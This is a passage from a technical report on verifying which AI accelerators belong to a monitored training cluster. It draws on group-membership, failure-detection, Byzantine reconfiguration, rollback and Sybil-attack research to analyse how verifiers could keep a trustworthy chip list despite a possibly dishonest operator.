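Designers can avoid the 1996 result by changing what the protocol has to achieve. Franceschetti and Bruck (2000), in *On the Possibility of Group Membership Protocols*, identified the main assumptions behind the proof and wrote a weaker specification that a protocol can meet. In an earlier version, *A Possible Solution to the Impossible Membership Problem* (1999), the central requirement is that participants maintain a consistent history of their views, so that they can put failures and recoveries in order. An auditor could use such a history to establish that server 300 dropped out before server 12 came back, but not why server 300 dropped out or whether its chips had stopped working.

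Lin and Hadzilacos, in *Asynchronous group membership with oracles*, keep the network asynchronous but add *oracles*, which supply information about which members to include or exclude. Their algorithm works if that information is good enough. For a cluster, the oracle might be an inspector who can check the server in person, but the operator's own maintenance log would be a poor choice.

Partial synchrony is the more common remedy. Protocols such as those of Dwork and colleagues never produce conflicting results, however long the delays, and they finish once the delays become bounded. Assuming that delays will become bounded is reasonable for the lines between four governments, but much less so for the path between a verifier and an accelerator, because the operator controls that path and can delay messages indefinitely.

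### Detectors that may be wrong

A *failure detector* puts the timing assumptions into a separate component, which reports the participants it suspects have crashed and may be wrong. Theorists judge a detector by its *completeness*, meaning that it eventually suspects every crashed participant permanently, and its *accuracy*, meaning that it doesn't suspect live ones. These terms are easy to confuse with the requirements on the membership list. A detector's completeness helps keep the list sound, because dead chips come off it, while its accuracy helps keep the list complete, because working chips stay on.

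An *eventually perfect* detector may make mistakes for a while, but after some point it suspects exactly the participants that have crashed. Engineers can build one in a partially synchronous network by starting with a short timeout and doubling it whenever a suspect turns out to be alive, so that it eventually exceeds the real delay. Nobody can build one in a fully asynchronous network, because the participants could use it to reach consensus, which Fischer and colleagues proved impossible in such a network.

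Consensus needs less than this. *Using Failure Detection and Consensus in the General Omission Failure Model* (Delporte-Gallet, Fauconnier and Freiling, 2006) explains that if participants fail only by crashing and a majority stay up, the weakest failure detector sufficient for consensus only has to name a leader. It may name different leaders at first, as long as it eventually gives every live participant the same live leader.

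A hostile operator can exploit the doubling rule by delivering replies just after the timeout expires, since the detector doubles the timeout each time. Starting from one second, ten such delays raise the timeout to 1,024 seconds, longer than the ten minutes between challenges. The verifiers should therefore cap the timeout, though the detector will then keep making mistakes if honest delays exceed the cap. The detector is also guaranteed only to stop making mistakes eventually. Nobody can tell when it has made its last one, so an auditor can't rely on the guarantee for any particular day's list.

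### When the host silences a working chip

Detectors for crash faults treat every participant as either alive and reachable or dead. A protected module inside a hostile host may be neither, because it can run correctly while the host drops some of its messages and delivers others.

*Secure Failure Detection and Consensus in TrustedPals* (Cortinas, Freiling and colleagues, 2012) redesigns the smart-card system of Fort and colleagues for networks without fixed time limits. In its model, a host can destroy its module or drop the module's messages. It can also mount a *buffering attack*, in which it stores messages on one channel and releases them later while the other channels work normally. For example, the first verifier might get server 300's replies promptly while the second gets them an hour late. In a *timing attack*, the host changes the speed of the module. The modules have no clock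 and measure time by counting their own steps, and the host can slow that count without limit. The same attack would defeat the thirty-minute permits if the operator could slow the clock that an accelerator uses to check them.

Cortinas and colleagues classify modules by whether they can communicate, because asking whether a module is "correct" makes little sense under these attacks. They assume a core group, containing a majority of the modules, whose members can all reach one another reliably and, after some point, on time. A module is *out-connected* if its messages reach this group and *in-connected* if the group's messages reach it. Indirect routes count, so if a host blocks everything its module sends to B and C but lets messages through to A, the module is still out-connected as long as A can pass them on.

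The detector gives each module a set of modules it considers out-connected and a yes-or-no answer on whether the module itself is in-connected. Eventually, every in-connected module permanently trusts all the out-connected ones and doesn't permanently trust any other. A module that has lost contact with the core group eventually detects this, so it can stop waiting for messages that will never arrive.

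Each module regularly sends every other module a numbered *heartbeat*, a short message showing that it is still running. The heartbeat carries a table of which modules can currently receive messages from which others. If an expected heartbeat doesn't arrive, the receiving module marks that connection as down. Each module also copies newer information from the tables it receives and combines the connections to find indirect routes. A module counts as out-connected if more than half of the modules can receive its messages, directly or through others.

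The heartbeats also carry the consensus protocol's messages. All heartbeats are encrypted, have the same length and go out at fixed intervals, so a host can't distinguish the ones that contain votes. If votes were sent separately, an operator could drop them and still deliver every heartbeat, making the module look healthy. Combining them slows the protocol, because each vote has to wait for the next heartbeat.

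The design would send a very large amount of data if all 16,384 accelerators took part. At one bit per connection, each table would be about 34 megabytes. If every chip sent its table to every other chip, one round of heartbeats would total roughly nine petabytes. Cortinas and colleagues note that compression could shrink the tables a great deal, but using a smaller group is simpler. A table for four verifiers needs only 16 bits.

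The larger obstacle is the assumption that a majority of hosts are honest. One operator controls all 2,048 servers in the example, so it could leave the accelerators with no core group. The detector is more useful among machines that belong to different verifiers. Even there, it can detect only that a module's messages aren't getting through, not whether the cause is a fault or the module's owner.

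### How many false absences to expect

With a challenge every ten minutes, each accelerator should reply 144 times a day. For 16,384 accelerators, that makes 2,359,296 expected replies. If one reply in a million misses the deadline for some harmless reason, the verifiers will record about 2.4 false absences every day. They can reduce this by counting a chip as absent only after it misses two challenges in a row:

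| Harmless timeouts per million replies | False absences if one miss counts | False absences if only two misses in a row count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 a day | One in about 1,160 years |
| 10 | 24 a day | One in about 12 years |
| 100 | 236 a day | One in about 42 days |

The last column is too optimistic because it treats each timeout as independent. A network switch that drops a reply may well still be faulty ten minutes later, and it may block replies from hundreds of chips at once. Verifiers should measure how often timeouts repeat before they rely on these numbers.

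Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used as many GPUs as the example cluster, gives a rough rate for genuine failures. It had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and Meta attributed about 78% of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, or about six a day. If each hardware problem silenced one accelerator, more than a quarter of recorded absences would be false at one harmless timeout per million, and about four-fifths at ten per million. The estimate is rough because a dead server silences eight accelerators, while some faults stop a training run but leave every chip able to answer. The figures also date from 2024 and cover a single run. The cluster's own repair records would be a better guide, but the operator keeps them and benefits from overstating its failures.

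False absences would do more harm with the expiring permits, because a large training run can stop when a single accelerator stops. If one missed reply were enough to cancel a permit, 2.4 false absences a day would add almost a third to the 7.8 unexpected interruptions a day. A thirty-minute permit that the chip can renew every ten minutes would stay valid after two missed replies.

Any such tolerance also gives the operator some freedom. If a chip counts as absent only after three misses in a row, the operator can block two of every three replies indefinitely. The chip stays on the list, but the verifiers get evidence of its presence only once every half hour.

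It would help to record "no reply" as a separate status instead of marking every chip "present" or "absent". *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) compares 40 protocols for attesting groups of devices. Some treat a device that doesn't respond in time as compromised, while others report unresponsive devices separately. Separate reporting suits an auditor better because it distinguishes a chip that failed its check from one that nobody heard from. If a reply arrives late, the auditor can then correct the record without withdrawing an accusation.

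The total number of silent chips can help explain why they are silent, even though a single silent chip cannot. If 7.8 servers fail each day and each takes six hours to repair, then on average about two servers, or 16 accelerators, are out of service at any moment. Ordinary breakdowns would therefore be a poor explanation for 48 servers staying silent all week.

This test depends heavily on the repair time. If the verifiers accept two weeks as normal, they should expect about 109 servers to be missing at any time. An operator that actually repairs servers in three days would have only about 23 out, and could pass off another 48 as broken. The verifiers should agree on a maximum repair time in advance, and they could ask to examine the broken parts. Even with a six-hour limit, an operator could probably hide one extra server among the genuine failures.

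### Treating a missed heartbeat as an alarm

Crash-tolerant protocols work around silence, but *DARPA*, a 2016 paper by Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues on networks of small embedded devices, treats it as a possible sign of attack. The paper assumes that an attacker who wants to take a device apart and extract its keys has to switch it off or disconnect it for a while. If the devices check on one another at intervals shorter than that time offline, the attack will leave a gap in the record of checks.

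Every device regularly broadcasts a signed, timestamped heartbeat, and its neighbours pass the heartbeat on. Each device logs the heartbeats it receives, and the verifier later collects the logs. Let $t_{hb}$ be the time between heartbeats, $\delta$ the largest difference between any two devices' clocks, $t_{tx}$ the longest time a message can take, and $T_{cap}$ the shortest time in which an attacker can capture a device. A device can be away without missing a heartbeat for at most $t_{hb} + 2\delta + t_{tx}$, so the protocol needs

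$$t_{hb} + 2\delta + t_{tx} < T_{cap}.$$

If heartbeats in the example cluster are ten minutes apart, clocks agree to within a second, and messages take at most two seconds, an accelerator could be away for at most 604 seconds without missing a heartbeat. Ibrahim and colleagues cite estimates that attacks which open up a chip take much longer, between several hours and several weeks. If those estimates hold for accelerators, a chip that has answered every challenge hasn't been through such an attack since the challenges began. It could still have been attacked before the first challenge, when the operator might already have had it for months.

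The protocol depends on every device measuring time. Ibrahim and colleagues found that malware could defeat an early version by changing the devices' clocks, so that they accepted heartbeats from a device that had been absent. They therefore require a clock that software can read but not change. The devices also monitor one another, so the protocol works only if at least one escapes capture, and an operator that owns all 16,384 accelerators could capture every one. Both problems are less serious if the verifiers send the challenges and keep the log themselves, using their own clocks.

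Attacks that don't interrupt the chip are a bigger problem. An attacker can sometimes work out a key by measuring a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions while it runs, which may take from a few minutes to a day. Ibrahim and colleagues exclude these attacks from their model, arguing that someone would probably notice the bulky equipment next to the device, but in the operator's own building that would be the operator's staff.

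The protocol also raises false alarms, because a broken device and a captured one both miss heartbeats. Ibrahim and colleagues accept this because their priority is to avoid missing a real attack. In their simulations, a round of heartbeats among 1,000 devices took about 13 seconds over very slow links, so frequent checks seem practical. Following up the alarms would take more work. If the verifiers assume that capture takes at least four hours, and repairs take six, every repaired server will have been away long enough for someone to tamper with its accelerators. At 7.8 failures a day, that would mean more than 400 inspections in 54 days. The verifiers could inspect a random sample, or have their own staff watch repairs that run past the four-hour limit.

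Some later protocols send fewer heartbeats or exclude absent devices automatically. As Ahmadi and colleagues describe, HolA starts sending heartbeats only after a device misses an attestation, and continues until the device answers or has been away long enough for an attacker to have captured it. slimIoT changes a shared secret during each attestation, so a device that was offline misses the new secret and can't take part again. If accelerators used slimIoT's method, a chip that was silent for long would be excluded, and the operator couldn't restore it by plugging the server back in. Chips away for repair would also be excluded, so the verifiers would need a way to readmit them.

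## Moving from one membership list to the next

The example cluster has about six hardware problems a day, so its membership list changes often. Servers drop out, spares replace them and repaired machines return. Each time, the verifiers need to replace the old list without losing track of which list applied when.

In group-membership theory, each version of the list is a *view* with a number. Schiper and Toueg define a view as a pair $(i, S)$, where $S$ is the set of members after $i$ changes. The membership service applies requests to add or remove members one at a time, so its history alternates between views and requests:

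$$v_0,\ o_1,\ v_1,\ o_2,\ v_2,\ \ldots$$

The views that a participant receives must all come from this history, in the same order. One verifier may still be using view 7 when another has reached view 8, but no two verifiers can have different versions of view 7.

A request can go out of date while it waits. Suppose the operator asks to add spare server 2,049 because server 300 is missing, and server 300 comes back before the verifiers act. Schiper and Toueg offer an optional rule under which the service carries out a request only in the view where someone made it. But if two reasonable requests arrive during the same view, only one can take effect, and whoever made the other has to ask again.

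### Tying each message to one list

Numbering the views doesn't settle which messages belong to which view. Isis, a 1980s system for building fault-tolerant programs, added a rule for this, now called *view synchrony* or virtual synchrony. *The Rampart Toolkit for Building High-Integrity Services* (Reiter, 1995) describes the rule as requiring all correct members that move together from one view to the next to deliver the same set of messages in between. To *deliver* a message is to hand it to the program that uses it. A protocol can hold back a message it has received until it has confirmed that the other members will deliver it too.

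The four verifiers could follow this rule by treating each new membership list as an event in the same stream as the chips' reports. Suppose only verifier C has received server 12's report when the verifiers are about to move from view 7 to view 8. Under the rule, either all four count the report in view 7 or none of them does. Without it, C might count the report in view 7 while the others left it out, and their records would differ even though no verifier had lied.

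The messages must also carry the view number in a form nobody can alter. In *Secure Agreement Protocols* (Reiter, 1994), members sign an acknowledgement that covers the sender's name, the view number and a sequence number. A member that receives a message for a view it hasn't reached stores the message until it reaches that view.

Existing accelerators could probably do the same without modification, because they already sign whatever nonce they receive. If the verifiers included the view number when computing their shared nonce, every signed report would be tied to one membership list. An auditor could check this years later if the verifiers had kept their random contributions.

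View synchrony covers only members that stay in the group. A verifier that loses its connection halfway through view 7 may have delivered reports that the others never received, so an auditor shouldn't treat its records for that view as equivalent to theirs.

### Specifications that useless protocols can meet

Membership is hard to define. In *On the Formal Specification of Group Membership Services* (1995), Anceaume, Charron-Bost and colleagues found the two most cited formal definitions unsatisfactory. One had flaws in its formalism and allowed undesirable behaviour, and useless protocols could satisfy the other.

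It's easy to see how this can happen. If a definition requires only that members never disagree about a view, a protocol that never leaves view 0 will satisfy it. Such a protocol would go on listing server 300 long after the server had gone for scrap. Schiper and Toueg exclude it by adding two liveness requirements: every correct participant eventually receives every view, and the service eventually carries out every request from a correct participant. (Their optional rule about outdated requests needs a weaker version of the second.)

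Even then, the definition doesn't cover the reasons for a request. Schiper and Toueg leave these out deliberately, because a group might remove a member that has crashed or one that has lost its security clearance. A service that removed 48 working servers at the operator's request would therefore meet every requirement. The verifiers have to decide what evidence justifies a change.

### Changing the group when some members lie

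Isis tolerated only benign failures, such as crashes. Reiter (1996) published a membership protocol that also works when some members are malicious, as long as fewer than one-third of each view's members are corrupt or have failed. It became a central part of Rampart, his toolkit for building services that keep working after an attacker has taken over some of their servers.

Each new view in Rampart adds or removes one member. In a view with $|V|$ members, at most

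$$f = \left\lfloor \frac{|V|-1}{3} \right\rfloor$$

may be corrupt. If at least $f+1$ honest members keep asking to remove someone, the protocol eventually does so. The corrupt members can't force a removal alone, because there are at most $f$ of them. A removed member has to rejoin before it can take part again.

The number of requests needed to remove a member can rise while members are waiting for the removal. In a group of seven, $f$ is two, so three honest requests are enough. If three newcomers join first, the group has ten members and needs four requests. Reiter therefore lets honest members block additions. If no honest member of the current view has enabled additions, the next view can only be smaller.

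The one-third limit has to hold in every view because the members of each view choose the next. Suppose ten machines maintain the list, three of them are corrupt, and an attacker delays an honest machine's messages until the others remove it. The group now has nine members and can tolerate only two corrupt ones, but it still has three. Three requests are also enough to remove a member from a group of nine, and the protocol can't distinguish honest requests from dishonest ones. The three corrupt machines can therefore remove the six remaining honest ones one by one within the protocol's rules, and each honest machine loses its vote when it is removed.

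Reiter acknowledges the weakness that starts this sequence. Corrupt members can cause the removal of honest ones, but only by delaying messages between honest members until some appear unreachable. An operator that carried the messages could do that. If the accelerators' own hosts were the members, the first view would already exceed the limit on corrupt members.

Four verifiers are also too few for this protocol to be much use, because removing one leaves three, and three can't tolerate a member that lies. The verifiers would do better to keep a fixed group and count an unreachable member as faulty rather than removing it. They could then change the list of accelerators as often as necessary without changing who votes on it.

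### Members who leave with their keys

The group's membership may change, since a treaty can gain or lose parties. Later research still assumes a limit on faults in each view and studies how to change membership safely. *Foundations of Dynamic BFT* (Duan and Zhang, 2022) formally defines Byzantine agreement among members that join and leave, and presents Dyno, a protocol for partially synchronous networks. Hydra, a protocol by Liu, Xu and colleagues, relies on weaker assumptions and uses temporary groups during the change.

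One requirement is a clean boundary between groups. *Transaction-Driven Dynamic Reconfiguration for Certificate-Based Payment Systems* (2026) requires that once a correct participant in a payment system has installed a new configuration, it not accept a certificate signed under the old one. The simplest way to ensure this is to pause while the group changes, but pausing reduces throughput, according to *Seamless Reconfiguration for DAG-BFT (Technical Report)* (2026). In that report's protocol, each block of data records the configuration it belongs to, and members of both the old and new groups keep working during the change. Verifiers who publish a list every ten minutes can pause and accept the lower throughput.

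Former members are a more serious problem because they still have their signing keys and may guard them less carefully. *On the Limits of Consensus under Dynamic Availability and Reconfiguration* (Nieto, Neu and Ren, 2025) explains that a newcomer usually starts from the last group it knows and checks each later decision and change of group in turn. Suppose three of the four original verifiers have closed their offices and someone obtains their keys. If three signatures make a list final, the thief can sign a false view 8 and a false history after it. An auditor who starts from view 7 would find valid signatures on both the true and false histories. Nieto and colleagues call this a *long-range attack*.

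*Asynchronous Reconfiguration with Byzantine Failures* (2020) describes a related attack, called "I still work here", that works on anyone who has missed a membership change. The attacker now controls the machines of former members and uses them to keep answering as if they were current members.

*Forward-secure signatures* are the usual remedy. The signer computes each period's secret key from the previous one, using a function that nobody can run backwards, and then deletes the old key. Someone who steals the June key therefore can't sign anything dated May. The public key stays the same throughout.

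This works only if the machine is running when its key is due to change. A protected component that has been off since May still has its May key, so a thief who opens it in June can sign for the weeks when it was off. Nieto and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect offline machines to keep updating their keys. They propose instead that each member perform a sign-off procedure once, when it leaves. A server could do this during an orderly retirement, but not after its power supply burns out.

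Newcomers can also get a recent checkpoint from a source they trust. Nieto and colleagues find this unsatisfactory for blockchains, because the consensus protocol then depends on an outside process that has already reached consensus. The objection is much weaker here, because the verifiers could publish the list fingerprints they exchange to guard against backdated reports.

### An AI cluster that forms its own group

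The closest published design for AI chips is the encrypted cluster formation protocol from Petrie and Aarne. It's part of their proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or *flexHEG*, in which each accelerator has a *guarantee processor* that monitors its use and checks that it follows agreed rules. The protocol has seven steps:

1. Someone declares a graph of which devices may send data to which others, with a unique identifier for each device.
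2. Each guarantee processor reads the graph and lists the devices it needs to send to.
3. It obtains those devices' public keys. In the *approval* version, it asks an external governance system for permission and receives the keys with an approval certificate, which may limit bandwidth or time. In the *decentralised* version, it looks the keys up in a local table.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the hardware that encrypts its outgoing data.
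5. It encrypts the session key with each approved recipient's public key and sends it to them.
6. Recipients decrypt the session keys and may check that they have approval to communicate with the senders.
7. They load the approved keys into the hardware that decrypts incoming data.

Petrie and Aarne designed this procedure to protect communication, and reading it as a membership protocol is an inference. On that reading, step 1 proposes a view, step 3 approves it, and the remaining steps install it.

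An operator can leave a chip off an ordinary membership list and go on using it, but a chip without a session key can't read the cluster's encrypted traffic. If every link between accelerators ran through a guarantee processor, hiding a chip would also cut it off from the training run. The operator could still use hidden chips separately, or connect accelerators that had no guarantee processors.

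The approval version gives the verifiers much more information than the decentralised one. Petrie and Aarne suggest that devices could have to report their cluster's configuration before starting a workload, so the governance system would have a membership list from the start. If the four verifiers ran that system jointly, they could number and sign each configuration. In the decentralised version, no outside party needs to receive the graph. The operator could also declare one graph to half the devices and a different one to the rest, since none of the seven steps compares the graphs.

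The local table contains the public keys of all genuine devices, and the manufacturer would normally supply it. For international use, Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production could publish its own table so that others can check the tables for consistency. That would help the verifiers reject invented chips, but it wouldn't show which genuine devices are in a particular cluster.

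### What cluster formation leaves open

The seven steps end once the cluster can communicate and include no procedure for removing a device. If server 300 leaves, its eight accelerators still have the session keys of every device that was sending to them. Each of those senders has to generate a new key and give it to its remaining recipients. If every accelerator exchanges data with 30 others, up to 240 senders have to replace their keys, which takes about 7,000 encrypted messages. If every accelerator sends directly to every other, replacing the keys takes about 268 million messages. Petrie and Aarne warn that public-key work could become significant in very large clusters that communicate this way.

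Secure Spread, discussed in *Exploring Adaptability of Secure Group Communication*, changes the group's key when the membership changes, so a member that has left or been removed can't decrypt later messages. The optional time limits on approval in flexHEG could have a similar effect, because a device that failed to renew its approval would eventually have to stop.

Re-entry is also undefined. A returning device might generate a new session key, as in step 4, or continue with a saved one. Continuing with a saved key could be dangerous because the encryption method, AES-GCM, requires the sender to choose a different number (also called a nonce) for each message. Petrie and Aarne note that using the same number twice could let an attacker work out the secret key. A device that restarted from an old copy of its memory might reuse a number in this way.

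The protocol doesn't put changes in order either. Suppose one approval removes server 300 and another, issued a minute later, adds it back after a repair. A device that receives them in reverse will end up without server 300. An operator could also present last week's approval certificate after the verifiers had withdrawn it. Both problems would disappear if each certificate carried a view number and devices refused any certificate with a lower number than the latest they had accepted.

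The most direct security weakness comes from the session keys. AI workloads often send the same data to many recipients, so each sender uses one key for all of them. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a compromised device could use the keys it holds to read those senders' transmissions or forge messages in their names. A device that receives data from 30 accelerators could impersonate all of them.

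A compromised neighbour could therefore make server 300 appear alive after it had gone, if the verifiers accepted heartbeats protected only by the session key. The verifiers should count only statements that an accelerator signs with its own private key. Petrie and Aarne propose a partial fix in which each sender occasionally signs a fingerprint of what it has sent. They add that the scheme has to allow for lost packets, because otherwise an honest sender's fingerprint might not match what arrived.

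### Fixing the group in advance

Some of these difficulties arise because the group is allowed to change. Petrie and Aarne point out that encryption could restrict a training run to a limited number of particular GPUs, and they compare this with RAND's Fixed Set proposal.

If the parties fix the list of permitted accelerators before the run begins, they don't need to agree on views or put changes in order. The operator can't introduce a new accelerator halfway through, and the verifiers can inspect every accelerator on the list beforehand. But the operator also can't replace servers that break. If one in ten of the cluster's six daily hardware problems destroyed a server, the operator would lose about 32 servers, or 256 accelerators, in 54 days.

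As a compromise, the parties could fix a larger pool and let the active group vary within it. For example, they might approve 2,100 servers in advance and allow any 2,048 of them to be active at once. Because each view would have to be a subset of the pool, a mistake in one view could still leave out a working server, but it couldn't add an accelerator that nobody had approved. The pool would change rarely, perhaps only after an inspection.

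### When a machine returns with an old memory

A fixed pool doesn't help against a *rollback attack*, in which an attacker restarts a protected component from an old saved state. The attack works because these components often store their encrypted data on an ordinary disk. After a restart, a component can check that it wrote the data, but not that the copy is the latest one.

In *TEE Is Not a Healer*, Keshavarzi, Chockler and Gotsman (2025) worked out how many machines a group needs to survive this. In their model, machines follow their program whenever they are running. A faulty machine may stop for good, keep restarting forever, or restart with old data. They study a *register*, a single stored value with copies on $n$ machines. The verifiers could use one to record the number of the latest view.

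Let $k$ be the largest number of faulty machines, $r$ the number of those that may roll back, and $b$ the number of healthy machines that may restart at least once. Keshavarzi and colleagues prove that a register can work in an asynchronous network exactly when

$$n \ge 2k + \min(b, r) + 1.$$

The minimum appears because the designer can choose between two methods:

- *Trust saved data.* Readers and writers each wait for $n-k$ machines. Any two groups of that size share at least $n-2k$ machines, and if this is more than $r$, at least one of them hasn't rolled back. This takes $2k+r+1$ machines.
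- *Distrust saved data.* A machine that has restarted still stores new values but never answers readers again. Writers wait for $n-k$ machines and readers for $k+1$, so the two groups always share a machine that has never restarted. There must be $k+1$ such machines left to answer, which takes $2k+b+1$ in total.

A group with one faulty machine that may roll back needs three machines if no healthy machine ever restarts, and four otherwise. Over several years every machine will probably restart, and a cautious designer may have to assume that every faulty one can roll back. The group then needs $3k+1$ machines to tolerate $k$ faulty ones, the same as for machines that can send false messages, so the protected hardware no longer reduces the number of machines.

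Recovering the lost data from the other machines seems an obvious solution, but Keshavarzi and colleagues warn that the simple version is unsafe. Suppose A, B and C store the latest view number, and a change is final once two of them have acknowledged it:

1. A receives view 8, acknowledges it, loses power and forgets it.
2. A restarts and asks B and C for the latest view. Neither has received view 8 yet, so A goes back to view 7.
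3. B receives view 8 and acknowledges it. With A's earlier acknowledgement that makes two, so view 8 is final.
4. An auditor asks A and C, and both answer with view 7.

The auditor has an outdated list even though nobody has lied. Keshavarzi and colleagues report finding safety bugs in some earlier designs for recoverable registers.

Their own recovery protocol, TEE-REX, allows any number of machines to roll back as long as this doesn't happen too often. Let $d$ be the number of machines that stop for good or never stop restarting, and $c$ the number that crash at least once. The group then needs

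$$n \ge d + c + 1.$$

Four machines can therefore cope with two crashes if at least one of the crashed machines recovers. If restarts become too frequent, TEE-REX may stall, but it won't return a wrong value. These results are for registers. Agreeing on a whole sequence of views is harder, so the verifiers should treat the numbers as a minimum.

The accelerators don't need this machinery if the verifiers keep the list. A returning accelerator can discard everything it saved, fetch the current signed view, answer a new challenge and generate a new session key. It should send nothing to other accelerators until a new view includes it.

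### A failure, a replacement and a return

The following example applies these rules to one server. The verifiers still use ten-minute challenges and require three signatures for a final list, and they remove a chip after three missed replies. The cluster has one spare server, number 2,049, which the verifiers have already inspected.

| View | Starts at | Active servers | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
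| 7 | 9:00 | 1 to 2,048 | 16,384 |
| 8 | 9:35 | 1 to 2,049, without 300 | 16,384 |
| 9 | 15:45 | 1 to 2,048 | 16,384 |

At 9:04 a power supply burns out in server 300, which has already answered the nine o'clock challenge. Its eight accelerators miss the challenges at 9:10, 9:20 and 9:30. The verifiers exchange the reports they have for view 7, check that the spare has answered a challenge, and sign view 8, which replaces all eight accelerators in one change. Devices that were sending to server 300 replace their session keys. Rampart changes one member at a time, so it would need sixteen views to remove eight accelerators and add eight others.

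View 7 lists server 300 until 9:35, although the server stopped at 9:04. An auditor who had only the list would credit the server with half an hour of work it didn't do. The verifiers should therefore record the time of each chip's last valid reply with the list.

Suppose the operator holds back verifier C's copy of server 300's nine o'clock report until 9:50. The nonce ties the report to view 7, so C can add it to the record as late evidence but can't use it to put the server back into view 8.

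Engineers finish the repair at 15:30. Server 300 starts up with a saved copy of view 7 and its old session keys, which no longer work because its neighbours have changed theirs. Its accelerators discard the saved data and answer a new challenge whose nonce includes the current view number, 8. The verifiers then sign view 9, which brings server 300 back and returns the spare to reserve. Devices that were sending to the spare replace their keys again.

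Views 7 and 9 contain the same chips. If the verifiers had signed only the set of chips, the operator could reuse the signatures from nine in the morning as proof of which chips were present in the afternoon. Signing the view number as well prevents this, because a signature on view 7 isn't valid for view 9.

The lists would differ if the engineers had also replaced one of the eight accelerators during the repair. View 9 would then include an identifier that hadn't appeared in either earlier view. The new chip could answer the challenge, but its signature wouldn't prove that it was inside server 300.

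## Matching the list to physical chips

The verifiers identify every accelerator, including the replacement in server 300, by its key. The earlier limits on $n$ and $f$ are stated in terms of participants, but a remote verifier can count only keys, so the limits hold only if each key belongs to exactly one chip. Even then, the verifiers have to establish where each chip is and whether the operator has chips it never listed.

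### One machine with many names

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur distinguishes *entities*, which are physical machines, from *identities*, which are the names they present to others, such as public keys. In a Sybil attack, one entity presents several identities. Suppose seven identities vote on the membership list under a rule that tolerates up to two dishonest identities. A dishonest machine that holds three of the seven exceeds that limit by itself.

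In Douceur's model, conditions favor the defenders because the network is synchronous and nobody can block a message. Even so, without a trusted authority to vouch for them, two machines can directly prove they are distinct only by doing something a single machine couldn't. A tester can set a task that uses up a machine's computing power, storage or bandwidth. For accelerators, this might be a different heavy calculation for each claimed chip, with a deadline too short for one chip to finish two.

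Douceur proved that such tests limit false identities only under strong conditions:

- *Equal resources.* A machine with $\rho$ times the resources of the weakest machine that the test must admit can pass as $\rho$ machines. An accelerator four times as fast as the oldest model in a cluster can pass as four old ones.
- *Simultaneous tests.* If a tester checks identities one after another, a single machine can take every test in turn, under a new name each time.
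- *Enough vouchers.* If a tester accepts anyone vouched for by $q$ accepted identities, then $q$ dishonest machines can vouch for as many invented ones as they like.
- *Coordinated testers.* If the testers work at different times, one weak machine can obtain $\lfloor |C|/q \rfloor$ identities, where $|C|$ is the number of honest testers. Suppose any two of the four verifiers can admit a chip. One chip could then pass A and B's test at nine under one name, and C and D's at ten under another.

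Douceur concludes that large distributed systems can't realistically meet these conditions. The example cluster comes closer than most, because its chips could all be the same model and four verifiers can agree on a time for the test. But a simultaneous test has to interrupt the training run, since a chip that keeps capacity free for training could use that capacity to answer for a second chip. Storage tests are a partial exception, because a tester can fill a machine's memory with random data and keep asking for samples of it, but a chip with full memory can't do much else. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* reports that some researchers propose resource tests as a minimal defence, to discourage attacks instead of preventing them.

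A passed test shows only that the operator can reach that much computing power before the deadline, perhaps in another building. The test also can't reveal hidden chips, because an operator that wants a short list won't submit them for testing.

### What a maker's certificate adds

*The Sybil Attacks and Defenses* (Mohaisen and Kim, 2013) sorts defences against Sybil attacks into trusted certification, resource testing and the use of social networks. The maker's certificate for an accelerator is trusted certification. An operator can't invent a chip by generating a new key, because NVIDIA wouldn't have certified that key. The verifiers also don't need to stop the training run to count chips.

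Douceur discusses devices like these, which contain an embedded key. He warns that they rely on a trusted agency even when nobody describes them that way, and that a seemingly unrelated change to the mechanism can undermine the whole system. Here the agency is NVIDIA, and the section on tamper-resistant hardware describes the risks.

The certificate links a key to a genuine chip at the time of manufacture, but it doesn't establish that the chip still holds the only copy of that key. Copied keys would bring back the Sybil problem, because someone with fifty of them could make one ordinary computer appear to be fifty accelerators, each with a valid certificate signed by NVIDIA.

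Comparing lists can expose some copies. If the same identifier answers fresh challenges in two distant clusters at the same moment, at least one answer came from somewhere other than the chip's supposed location. The comparison doesn't show which, and it finds nothing if the original chip is switched off. A resource test can help here. If each key has to sign the result of a heavy calculation, and all the keys are tested at the same time, fifty copied keys need roughly fifty accelerators' worth of computing power. Combining the two methods is an inference from Douceur's results, not a published design for AI chips.

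A relay attack doesn't require a stolen key. The verifiers can't tell from the certificate that a genuine chip is answering from another building, so they need evidence about the physical chip or its distance from them.

### A fingerprint made of memory delays

Alpay and Alpay propose both kinds of evidence for customers who rent a GPU and have no access to the vendor's attestation. A GPU contains many small processors called *streaming multiprocessors* (SMs), and the time an SM takes to read memory depends partly on its place on the chip. Their program runs one SM at a time through a chain of reads, each dependent on the one before, and counts the clock cycles. This produces a table of delays for each SM and each memory region it samples.

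The software reduces this table to summary statistics. It then combines them with cryptographic fingerprints of the program, its settings and the network measurements to make a *topology certificate*. A verifier can check the certificate without owning a GPU.

The tests used five rented GPUs: a V100, an H200, an RTX 5090, an RTX PRO 6000 and a B200. Over six hours at full load on the RTX 5090, the delay for a typical SM varied by only 0.09 cycles, and every later table had a correlation above 0.9997 with the first. To test whether the tables could be used to tell chips apart, Alpay and Alpay compared the RTX 5090's 170 SMs with the RTX PRO 6000's 188. They removed differences in average delay and scale, then found the most similar other SM for each SM and assigned it to that SM's chip. All 358 assignments were correct.

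A perfect score here is weaker evidence than it sounds because these are two different products, which a verifier could distinguish by counting their SMs. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge this and rely on earlier research for the claim that chips of the same model also differ. The experiments give no error rate for such chips. If all 16,384 accelerators in the example cluster are the same model, they form about 134 million pairs. Even if only one pair in a million matched by accident, about 134 pairs would be hard to tell apart.

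The evidence better supports using the method to check the type of chip. On the V100, the program found no division in the memory system. The H200's SMs fell into two groups of 66, with a delay of 31 cycles for reading across the divide, and the B200's fell into two groups of 74, with a delay of 30. An operator that listed B200s and installed V100s would probably fail this check, but an operator that swapped one B200 for another would not.

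The measurements also pass through the operator's host, and no protected hardware signs them. A dishonest host might send a table recorded earlier. Alpay and Alpay limit their guarantee to cooperative hosts and say vendor attestation is stronger where it exists. For chips that can attest, the fingerprint might be a second check, because someone with a copied key would also have to imitate the original chip's delays.

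### What network delay can establish

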